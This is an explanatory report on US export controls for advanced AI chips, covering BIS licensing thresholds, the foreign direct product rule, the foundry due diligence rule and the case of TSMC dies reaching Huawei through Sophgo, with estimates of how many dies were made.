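# Enforcing semiconductor export controls: chip smuggling, foundry safeguards and the TSMC-Huawei case

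## Which chips are controlled and who must get a licence

Semiconductor export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain chips, or the tools and designs for making them, to certain countries or customers. The United States has applied such controls to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips since October 2022, mainly to keep them from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on licence applications and pursues violators. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

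In explaining the AI chip controls it revised that year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that advanced chips and the AI models trained on them can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons, and can be used for high-tech surveillance. It added that China's government wants these chips and models in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

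Controlled chips have still reached Chinese buyers. Smugglers have moved finished processors through third countries, and foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, have filled orders for customers who passed the product to a barred company. In the best-known foundry case, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made dies, the single pieces of patterned silicon cut from a wafer, for the Chinese designer Sophgo. Analysts later found them inside AI processors sold by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and computing company. Understanding what went wrong in either kind of case requires knowing who handles a chip on its way to a data centre and when someone should have applied for a licence.

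### From the design to the data centre

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, owns no chip factory. Its engineers in California design a chip and send the layout file to TSMC in Taiwan. Sending that file is an export even though no goods have shipped, because BIS controls the technology and software for making listed chips as well as the chips themselves.

TSMC prints the design onto silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into dies. A packaging company then mounts the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that most AI processors need, and seals and tests the result. Such contractors are called OSATs, for "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test", though TSMC itself does much of this work for Nvidia. If the die leaves Taiwan for a packaging plant in another foreign country, the shipment counts as a "reexport", a term BIS also uses for exports from abroad of foreign-made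 goods. If the die stays in Taiwan but its end user or end use changes, BIS calls that a "transfer (in-country)".

The server maker then fits the processors, often eight at a time, into a computer. The computer is controlled too, because BIS keeps parallel entries for computers that contain a listed chip. The server maker sells to a distributor or directly to a data-centre operator. A sale out of a warehouse in Texas is an export, a shipment from Taiwan to Singapore is a reexport, and a deal between two companies in Kuala Lumpur can be an in-country transfer. Finally, the operator rents out computing time over the internet, perhaps to a customer on another continent, without moving any goods. BIS did not give this step its own licence requirement until November 2026.

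Whoever makes a shipment is generally responsible for obtaining the licence. This is awkward in practice because the chip's designer knows exactly how fast it is but may not know who the final buyer will be, while a reseller four steps later has met the buyer but has a strong commercial incentive not to ask many questions.

### Measuring a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts controlled goods into numbered entries on its Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers AI processors, and paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful of them. The February 2025 correction to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines the two quantities that determine whether a chip is covered.

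The first is total processing performance (TPP). AI workloads consist largely of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a third, and manufacturers count each such step as two operations. TPP is the chip's theoretical peak rate of operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers that go into the multiplication:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

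The formula includes bit length because chips run faster at lower precision. A processor that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers can typically perform about 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both figures give a TPP of 4,800. If the results differ, the highest one counts. If a chip has several processing units, its TPP is the sum of their scores.

Nvidia's H200 data-centre processor, for example, has a listed speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. BIS counts only the rate without sparsity, which is half as high, at 989.5 trillion. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 8-bit figures give the same TPP.

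Performance density, the second quantity, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies. The H200's die measures roughly 814 square millimetres, so its density is a little over 19. A chip falls under 3A090.a if it meets either of these conditions:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more

The H200's TPP is more than three times the first threshold. The second threshold is meant to stop designers from evading the first by splitting up a chip. If a designer cut the H200 into four smaller processors, each would have a TPP just under 4,000, below the first threshold, and a buyer could order four times as many. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19 and it would remain controlled. Adding cheap silicon from an older process would not lower the density either, because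 the area counts only dies whose process uses non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in modern advanced chips.

A second band, 3A090.b, covers weaker data-centre chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Neither band covers processors that are not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800, which excludes most gaming cards. Paragraph c covers HBM sold on its own if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of package. That matters to a company such as Huawei, which needs the memory as well as the processor die.

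Fixed thresholds have a predictable weakness: companies design chips to fit just under them. Nvidia's H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, both just below the 3A090.b limits. Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the US limits for China, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). The chip is still quite useful because it has fast memory, which TPP does not measure.

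### Which buyers need a licence

An item's TPP determines how it is classified, but whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the destination and on who is behind the purchase.

BIS sorts countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. For this purpose, BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China and lists Macau separately but treats it the same way. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain other countries that raise national-security or missile-proliferation concerns. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule restored an earlier licence requirement for AI chips going to all three groups and added five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (the passing of goods to a user or place that no licence covers).

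A Chinese company can open a subsidiary almost anywhere, so controls based only on destination would be easy to get around. BIS therefore added an ownership test in October 2023. A licence is required if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the chips are going. Sellers must now find out who owns their customer as well as where the chips will be delivered.

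The Entity List names companies and other parties whose activities the US government judges contrary to its security or foreign policy, and a seller needs a licence to send them controlled goods. The list's current statutory basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. For many listed companies, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary components, so even a chip far below the 3A090 thresholds may need a licence if a listed company will receive it.

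A subsidiary that is not itself on the list is not currently covered automatically by its parent's listing, but the policy is unsettled. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending the restrictions to certain affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it that November for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

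### Why an American rule binds a factory in Taiwan

The Entity List alone was not enough to cut off Huawei's chip supply. BIS put the company on the list in May 2019, which cut it off from goods made in the United States. But Huawei designed its own processors and had TSMC make them in Taiwan. These chips contained too little American material to fall under the EAR, so TSMC could legally continue to supply them, and it did so.

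BIS closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a good made entirely abroad, even one with no American parts, is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is the product of such technology. Most chip designers use American design software, and advanced foundries everywhere depend on etching, deposition and inspection machines from US companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so the second condition covers practically every advanced chip.

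The rule would be unmanageable if it applied to all of them, so BIS ties it to particular products, destinations or customers. In May 2020 BIS applied a version to chips that foundries made to Huawei's designs. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by someone else until that August, when BIS widened the rule to cover transactions in which Huawei was a purchaser, an intermediary or the end user. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September 2020.

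BIS has since used the same method against other companies. In October 2023 it listed two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, with a marking that brings foreign-made chips under the rule. Foundries need a licence before sending chips to these companies or to anyone acting for them, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The inclusion of anyone acting for them matters a great deal in a case like Sophgo's. BIS added more such rules in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Another version of the rule covers AI chips based on what the chip can do rather than on who has been listed, and the November 2026 rule kept that version's worldwide reach.

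So a foundry may need a licence either because the chip is powerful enough to fall under 3A090 or because the customer is a front for a listed company. The foundry cannot tell whether the customer is a front by measuring the die, however accurately it does so.

### What counts as knowing

Many of these requirements apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of some fact, such as that a listed company is a party to the deal. The EAR define knowledge to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that the fact is true or will become true. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning others.

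A foundry might receive an order from a new customer, a small company with no record in AI, for a very large die that closely resembles one the foundry used to make for Huawei. Nobody has told the foundry that Huawei is involved. A prosecutor could still argue that the people who accepted the order were aware of a high probability that it was, and chose not to check. The foundry's lawyers would answer that the resemblance falls well short of showing a high probability, and that the customer signed a statement denying Huawei's involvement. Both arguments are reasonable, which is why enforcement depends so heavily on what a company asked and when.

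BIS tries to limit disputes by publishing "red flags", warning signs that should lead a seller to inquire further before shipping. The 2023 rule added five. A violation does not always require knowledge, however. A company that ships a 3A090.a chip directly to China without a licence can face a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake about the paperwork.

### How the AI chip controls took shape

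The Huawei controls targeted one company, but in October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of any processor above certain limits, whoever the buyer. Originally, a processor was controlled only if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Within weeks Nvidia responded with the A800, essentially its A100 processor with slower connections, and it later made a similar version of the more powerful H100. Nvidia could legally sell both modified chips to China, and they were nearly as good as the originals for many purposes.

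The October 2023 revision replaced the connection-speed test with TPP and performance density. It also extended the controls to more countries and introduced the ownership test. BIS would now apply a "presumption of denial" to licence applications for China, refusing them unless the applicant could show an exceptional reason to approve.

In the 2023 text, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answers industry's objections to the 2022 rule one by one. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, so smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful business to be safe. BIS denied this but simplified the calculations. Others wanted more time before new rules took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers six months to stockpile. That seems right, but the A800 suggests that rushed drafting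 causes problems too.

A third change, the AI Diffusion Rule, was never enforced. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last days. The rule would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers, and would have controlled the weights of certain closed AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but that same month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations, and Morrison Foerster describe a long period of uncertainty about which parts still applied. BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026.

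### Licensed sales to China since January 2026

In April 2025 the US government halted sales of the H20 to China, even though the chip was below the published thresholds, and about three months later it let them resume. A larger change came on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for exports to China with case-by-case review for a range of chips that includes the H200.

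To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's competing MI325X, which the rule also names, has a TPP of about 20,900, so the TPP limit appears to have been set to include it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200 is far above that limit, with a TPP of roughly 36,000.

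The seller must also satisfy a long list of conditions:

- **Supply at home.** Sales to China must not delay any US customer's order or take foundry capacity that would otherwise serve US customers.
- **Volume.** The computing power of a given product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check every shipment, on US soil, before it leaves. It may test a sample rather than every chip.
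- **End use.** The chips may not go to military or weapons users or to parties on the Entity List, and none of these may have remote access to them.
- **Screening by the buyer.** The buyer must describe how it vets its own customers and how it guards the site. The seller must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers from China and six other countries.

The government also has a mechanism for collecting a 25% fee from the exporters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*.

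Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed in an afternoon, but to learn whether a Chinese cloud company has let a military institute log in, BIS depends largely on what the buyer tells the seller and the seller passes on. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks fit, which leaves open how it would do so inside a Chinese data centre.

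The new policy covers only exports from the United States. Applications to ship chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do applications to sell them to a Chinese company's data centre outside China. Under the January rule, a Chinese firm was therefore more likely to get a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in Johor. This is an odd result for a policy meant to keep computing power out of China, though the reason is probably that the direct route brings every shipment through an American laboratory.

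The number of chips approved for sale to China is a poor guide to how many arrived. From December 2025 through May 2026 the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to House committee figures reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in its third quarter, but had stopped shipping them to China by mid-November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).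 Because some H200s were sold to China legally, finding one in a Chinese server rack no longer proves smuggling, and investigators have to establish which sale it came from.

The latest change concerns remote access to chips that never enter China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier has knowledge that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s at 15,800 each, or 95 servers of eight, which is a small installation by current standards. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.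 Data centres that were already providing such access have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Morrison Foerster call some of the agency's assertions about the legality of those earlier arrangements "contestable". Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule.

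## How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei

TSMC made Huawei's first large AI processor, the Ascend 910, until the tightened US rule ended its shipments to Huawei in September 2020. The cutoff came when Huawei was about to challenge Nvidia in China, with the backing of a government that wanted foreign hardware out of its offices, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

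Huawei's remaining option was SMIC, China's largest foundry. Since July 2021, SMIC has run a "7-nanometre" production line, roughly the generation of technology that TSMC had used for Huawei's AI chips. But its yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, was poor. A source told CSIS that only about 20% of the Ascend dies SMIC made were fully functional, and US controls had left the company short of the inspection and measuring tools that would help it improve.

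Huawei regained access to TSMC through Sophgo. In 2023 and 2024, Sophgo ordered wafers from TSMC as if they were for its own products, according to an August 2026 letter from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, to Kessler, the head of BIS.

Sophgo, the customer, was not on the Entity List at the time, so its name alone did not rule out the order. It was a working chip company that specialised in AI chips for particular tasks, and it had ties to Bitmain, a well-known maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. It was also not unusual for a Chinese firm to use TSMC's advanced production lines. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi still use them for their processors.

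### The teardown of October 2024

Huawei sells the Ascend 910B, the successor to the Ascend 910, on cards that customers fit into servers. In autumn 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm that takes electronics apart, examined the processor on one of these cards, the Atlas 300T A2. Such laboratories typically remove a chip's packaging, photograph the die and measure features that differ between foundries' processes. TechInsights concluded that TSMC had made the die, although earlier reports had named SMIC. Shilov's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm suspected acting as a Huawei proxy* reports that the chip Sophgo had ordered also closely resembled the older Ascend 910.

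The public learned of this in stages. By 18 October, TSMC was responding to press reports of a US inquiry into whether it had made AI or smartphone chips for Huawei (Fortune, 2024). TSMC said that month that it was in touch with the Commerce Department and had no indication that it was under investigation, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TSMC cut off Sophgo and told the US government about the incident.

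Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. It investigated internally and sent TSMC a report meant to clear the company. Huawei, more oddly, denied ever having brought the 910B to market.

Sophgo's denial is hard to reconcile with the match between the two chips. An Ascend die has to fit Huawei's package and run Huawei's software, so it is difficult to see why Sophgo would have wanted it except to supply Huawei. In Shilov's account, though, Sophgo denied only *direct* business links, which would be compatible with a sale through an intermediary.

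In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips to China that were of the 7-nanometre generation or newer and could be used for AI. On 15 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Sophgo and 15 other parties to the Entity List and issued a rule telling foundries to treat advanced chips as controlled until shown otherwise. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) says the companies were listed because they were acting "at the behest of Beijing" to advance China's goal of making its own advanced chips. The announcement does not mention Huawei, and although the listing cut Sophgo off, it is not an official finding that Sophgo passed on the dies.

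### What TSMC could see, and what it took on trust

The layout file that a customer sends describes every shape on every layer of the chip. The foundry's software checks these shapes against the rules of the manufacturing process, such as the minimum distance between wires. Engineers then produce the masks used to print the pattern on silicon. These steps establish whether the factory can make the chip, and the result doesn't depend on who designed it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China* concludes that TSMC cannot determine at any point who developed a chip or where it will end up.

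That excuses TSMC too much, because it had several clues. The Ascend die measures 665.61 square millimetres, according to CSIS, while one of Huawei's recent phone processors measures 137 and the largest die that the usual equipment can print is about 850. Large AI dies also tend to have a recognisable layout, with the same block of arithmetic circuits repeated many times and wide connections for high-bandwidth memory along the edges. The volume was high, at tens of thousands of wafers on the estimates below. TSMC had also made a closely related chip for Huawei only a few years before, although it is not public whether anyone there still had the old design or compared the two.

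Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, said in Reuters' *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*, published in April 2025, that TSMC should not have made the chip for any company headquartered in China. The design was for AI, he said, and there was a risk that the chips would go on to a restricted party such as Huawei. On this view, TSMC should have refused the order because of the kind of chip it was, even without knowing that Huawei was involved.

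The layout alone does not settle a chip's official performance, however. Peak speed depends on the number of arithmetic units, which a foundry could in principle count, and on the clock rate, which the designer chooses. A rough calculation shows how much room this left. According to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a Huawei system of 384 Ascend 910C processors performs about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That is about 781 trillion for each processor. The 910C contains two dies of the kind found in the 910B, so each die manages about 391 trillion:

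391 × 16 ≈ 6,250 TPP

6,250 ÷ 665.61 ≈ 9.4 TPP per square millimetre

A single Ascend die is therefore well over the October 2023 limit of 4,800. A designer who wanted to pass it off as uncontrolled, but admitted that it was for data centres, would have to declare a TPP below about 2,130, roughly a third of the true figure, to escape the lower band as well. If the designer said that the chip was for something else, such as a camera system or a factory machine, any figure under 4,800 would do, and understating the clock rate by a quarter would be enough to reach it.

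Neither Sophgo's declarations to TSMC nor TSMC's questions are public. According to Moolenaar's letter, before January 2025 Chinese companies or their fronts could "simply lie" to a foundry about a chip's specifications and its final user. Bloomberg reports that Sophgo did not disclose that the dies would go to Huawei. Checking who owned Sophgo and who its customers were might have exposed the problem, but a signed statement was much easier for both sides, and TSMC could have lost a large order by questioning it.

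TSMC did not see what happened to the wafers after they left its factory. The chips still had to be packaged and assembled into a card before the product carried Huawei's name. In its annual report, quoted by Tom's Hardware, TSMC says that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits" what it can learn about the later use of its chips, and that it therefore cannot fully ensure that nobody diverts them. That limit is real, but a teardown of a Huawei card exposed the scheme, and a company of TSMC's size could have obtained a card and done the same. This check would still have come late, because a teardown can only begin once the product is on sale, and by October 2024 TSMC had been filling Sophgo's orders since 2023.

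### How many dies the orders produced

Public estimates of how many chips TSMC had made rose quickly. In February 2025, when Kessler had his Senate nomination hearing, Karen Freifeld of Reuters was still reporting hundreds of thousands of chips. In March, government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies and that Huawei now had all of them. In April, Heim estimated that nearly 3 million dies matched Sophgo's design and said they had "likely" ended up with Huawei. Later that month, Patel, Nishball and Xie of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis put the order at 2.9 million dies and its value at about $500 million.

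That last sum is now widely cited, but it seems to come from a single source. Moolenaar's letter attributes it to SemiAnalysis, and the research group Epoch AI gives the same amount in its 2026 study of Huawei's chip production. The possible $1 billion penalty that Reuters reported is consistent with it, since the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. But the SemiAnalysis article came out eight days after the Reuters one and discusses the penalty, so the two figures may not be independent. TSMC and the Commerce Department have published no figure.

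One can at least test whether the money and the dies fit together. The first step is to find how many dies a wafer holds. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across, with an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Dividing by the die area gives 106, but rectangular dies at the round edge are incomplete. A common approximation subtracts these:

dies per wafer ≈ πr² ÷ A − 2πr ÷ √(2A)

Here r is the wafer's radius (150 millimetres) and A is the die area (665.61 square millimetres). The result is 106 − 26 = 80, which matches CSIS's estimate.

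TSMC does not publish its prices, so this calculation assumes a round $10,000 per wafer for its 7-nanometre process. At that price, a $500 million order buys 50,000 wafers, with room for 4 million dies. The number of usable dies depends on the yield. The last column below also allows for packaging failures, which CSIS's industry sources estimate affect roughly 25% of 910C processors.

| Assumed yield | Usable dies | Pairs of dies | Finished 910Cs |
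|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 million | 1.0 million | 750,000 |
| 72.5% | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.09 million |

So the officials' figure and the SemiAnalysis figure could both describe the same $500 million order, with different assumptions about how many dies worked.

A yield of 72.5% is plausible for such a large die, but not conservative. When Nvidia moved its data-centre processors to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020, about 41.5% of dies were free of defects, according to CSIS. Nvidia's die was larger, at about 826 square millimetres, and yield falls exponentially with area if defects are spread evenly. At the same defect density, about 0.11 per square centimetre, the Ascend die would have a yield of 49%. A yield of 72.5% requires less than half that density. But TSMC had three or four more years to improve the process before it filled Sophgo's orders, and a chip with a minor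 flaw can sometimes be sold as a slower model.

The required yield depends heavily on the price per wafer. At $8,000 a wafer, the order would cover 62,500 wafers, and producing 2.9 million good dies would take a yield of only 58%. At $12,000 it would take 87%, which looks too high for a die this size. Above about $13,800, even a perfect yield would not produce enough dies. If Sophgo paid a premium, either the order was worth more than $500 million or Huawei received fewer than 2.9 million working dies.

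The SemiAnalysis total also assumes, without saying so, that no dies are lost in packaging. Patel, Nishball and Xie write that 2.9 million dies are enough for 800,000 of the single-die 910B and 1.05 million of the dual-die 910C, which together would use exactly 2.9 million dies. Those quantities are therefore an upper limit on what Huawei could build from the stock.

### What the dies did for Huawei's output

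SMIC could not have replaced this supply quickly. At CSIS's figure of about 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed 125,000 wafers to make 2 million dies and 181,000 to make 2.9 million. CSIS puts SMIC's 7-nanometre output in this period at 20,000 wafers a month. Matching the TSMC dies would therefore have taken six to nine months of SMIC's entire production on that process, which also had to supply chips for Huawei's phones and SMIC's other customers.

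In September 2025 Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If every 2024 unit was a 910B, the two years together required about 2 million dies, or about 2.4 million after packaging losses on the 910C. A stock of 2.9 million dies would have been enough for both years. SMIC supplied some dies, but Patel and colleagues say that what they call the "die bank" kept Huawei supplied through both years, and that Ascend production would have been much lower without it.

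Physical evidence supports this. Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote in April 2025 that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910B and 910C processors and that all of them contained TSMC dies. In August, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. Bloomberg reported on 3 October that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with an older type of high-bandwidth memory and parts from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

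The October 2025 report is better explained by the first leak than by a second. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC said that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed a year earlier, not a newer product, and that TSMC had since stopped making and selling it. This is consistent with Huawei using up a stockpile, but it does not rule out other channels. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues believe that Huawei used shell companies to have TSMC make networking chips for its large AI systems, and that TSMC also made a Huawei data-centre CPU on the more advanced 5-nanometre process. In April, Patel, Nishball and Xie had passed on a rumour, which they said they could not verify, that Huawei was still receiving TSMC wafers through another firm. No US agency has publicly confirmed any of these claims.

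The dies also complicate official statements about Huawei's capacity. Zafar reports in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* that Kessler told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that China could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues call that number far too low. They may disagree with Kessler partly because an estimate of what Chinese factories can produce from scratch excludes stockpiled Taiwanese dies. A million 910Cs assembled from those dies would equal five years of production at Kessler's maximum rate.

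A 910C can in theory perform about 79% as many 16-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, the model before the H200. By that measure, the 750,000 to 1.09 million processors in the table would match roughly 590,000 to 860,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total output for 2026 at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's at 23 million. The 910C's actual performance was probably lower than its theoretical performance. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, reportedly found that a 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance when running a trained model and was unattractive for training one. Huawei's software was also less mature than Nvidia's.

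Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory to go with the logic dies, eight stacks for each 910C. It could use the dies because Chinese buyers had accumulated about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung and mostly before US memory controls took effect at the end of 2024. By SemiAnalysis's count, that was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. By late 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected memory to limit production more than logic dies would, and forecast that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 unless it obtained more memory.

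That forecast now looks wrong, at least in the number of units. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. About half of the 2026 processors are a new model, the 950PR, which probably uses slower but more plentiful memory. Epoch AI expects the stock of foreign dies and memory to run out during 2026. The new 950 series depends much more on SMIC and uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each instead of about 665, probably because smaller dies suffer less from SMIC's high defect rate. Huawei mainly gained time from TSMC, because it could sell AI processors in volume for two years while SMIC got ready to supply the next generation.

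### What is still unproven, and where the investigation stands

There is no serious dispute that TSMC made dies to a design that Sophgo ordered, and that dies of that design were inside Huawei's processors. TSMC accepted this in its statement about the 910C. According to CSIS, an unnamed Taiwanese official told the *New York Times* that the chips "ended up in the hands of Huawei".

Sophgo's role is unproven. Moolenaar calls the company a front for Huawei and Epoch AI calls it a shell, though "shell" seems wrong for a company that sells its own chips. Neither has published evidence of an agreement between Sophgo and Huawei, and Sophgo denies having had one. The public record does not show how the dies moved from Sophgo to Huawei, whether another company stood between them, who paid for the wafers or who prepared the layout file. It also does not show whether anyone at TSMC had suspicions before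 the teardown.

As of August 2026, the Commerce Department had not accused TSMC of knowingly supplying Huawei. It may not need to, because some violations don't require knowledge, and a chip with a TPP of 6,250 required a licence for a Chinese buyer even if Huawei was not involved. Kessler testified in July 2026 that a chipmaker supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls, according to a letter to him from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026). If Sophgo lied, TSMC has a good argument for leniency, but not necessarily a complete defence.

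Reuters reported in April 2025, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo and that a settlement could cost the company $1 billion or more. TSMC said it was cooperating. Within days, Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that TSMC "is being fined", and Notebookcheck later described the fine as already imposed. But Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential" in his letter sixteen months after the Reuters report.

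Moolenaar also asked BIS to brief the committee by 31 August 2026 on any further diversion caused by foundries not following the January 2025 rule. When Alexandra Alper of Reuters reported on the letter, the Commerce Department, TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei did not respond to requests for comment. By early December 2026, no charge, settlement or fine appeared to have been made public. The inquiry may still be open, because the department usually begins by sending a company a proposed charging letter, with 30 days to respond, and a case can reach that stage without any public announcement.

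## How a foundry must test an order for an advanced chip

Before BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule on 15 January 2025, the day it put Sophgo on the Entity List, a foundry could generally rely on a customer's datasheet unless something about the order looked wrong. Since 31 January 2025, a foundry that makes an advanced logic chip has had to presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip until the foundry can show otherwise, and the customer's own statement is usually not enough.

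Packaging companies must make the same presumption, but no one further along the supply chain has to. A phone maker that receives the finished processor still classifies it by TPP and performance density.

### Which chips the presumption covers

A foundry first checks the manufacturing process, which it already knows. The presumption covers every logic chip (one that computes, as opposed to memory) made on the "16/14 nanometer node" or a smaller one, and every logic chip with non-planar transistors, whatever the node.

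In an older, planar transistor, current flows through a flat channel at the surface of the silicon. In a non-planar transistor, the channel typically stands up like a fin and the gate that switches it wraps around three sides, which reduces leakage. The big foundries moved to fins at about 16 or 14 nanometres, so the two conditions mostly cover the same chips. The non-planar condition adds exceptions such as Intel's 22-nanometre process, which already had fins. It also prevents a foundry from escaping the rule by renaming its process, since node names no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip.

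This covers far more than AI processors. Almost every recent phone and laptop contains at least one such chip, as do many cars and televisions.

The foundry must presume that each of these chips falls under entry 3A090.a, the higher band of AI processors, and that its designer intends it for data centres. The second presumption prevents a dishonest customer from evading export controls by calling an AI processor a camera chip and slightly understating its speed.

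A foundry with a new order would therefore work through these questions:

1. Is this a logic chip on the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or one with non-planar transistors? If not, the presumption does not apply.
2. Has BIS approved the designer, or does the designer meet the conditions for an "authorized" one? If so, the designer's datasheet can settle whether the chip falls under 3A090.a.
3. If not, will the foundry package the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or will a packaging company on BIS's approved list do it? If so, whichever company does the packaging can count the transistors, and a low enough number overcomes the presumption.
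4. If neither applies, the foundry must treat the chip as a 3A090.a item and get whatever licence that requires.

Since 19 November 2026, the answer to the third question has also depended on where the designer and its ultimate parent are based.

### Why BIS settled on counting transistors

BIS had first tried a softer approach. Its October 2023 rule made it a red flag if a product would contain both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors. A foundry that could not resolve its doubts had to go to BIS.

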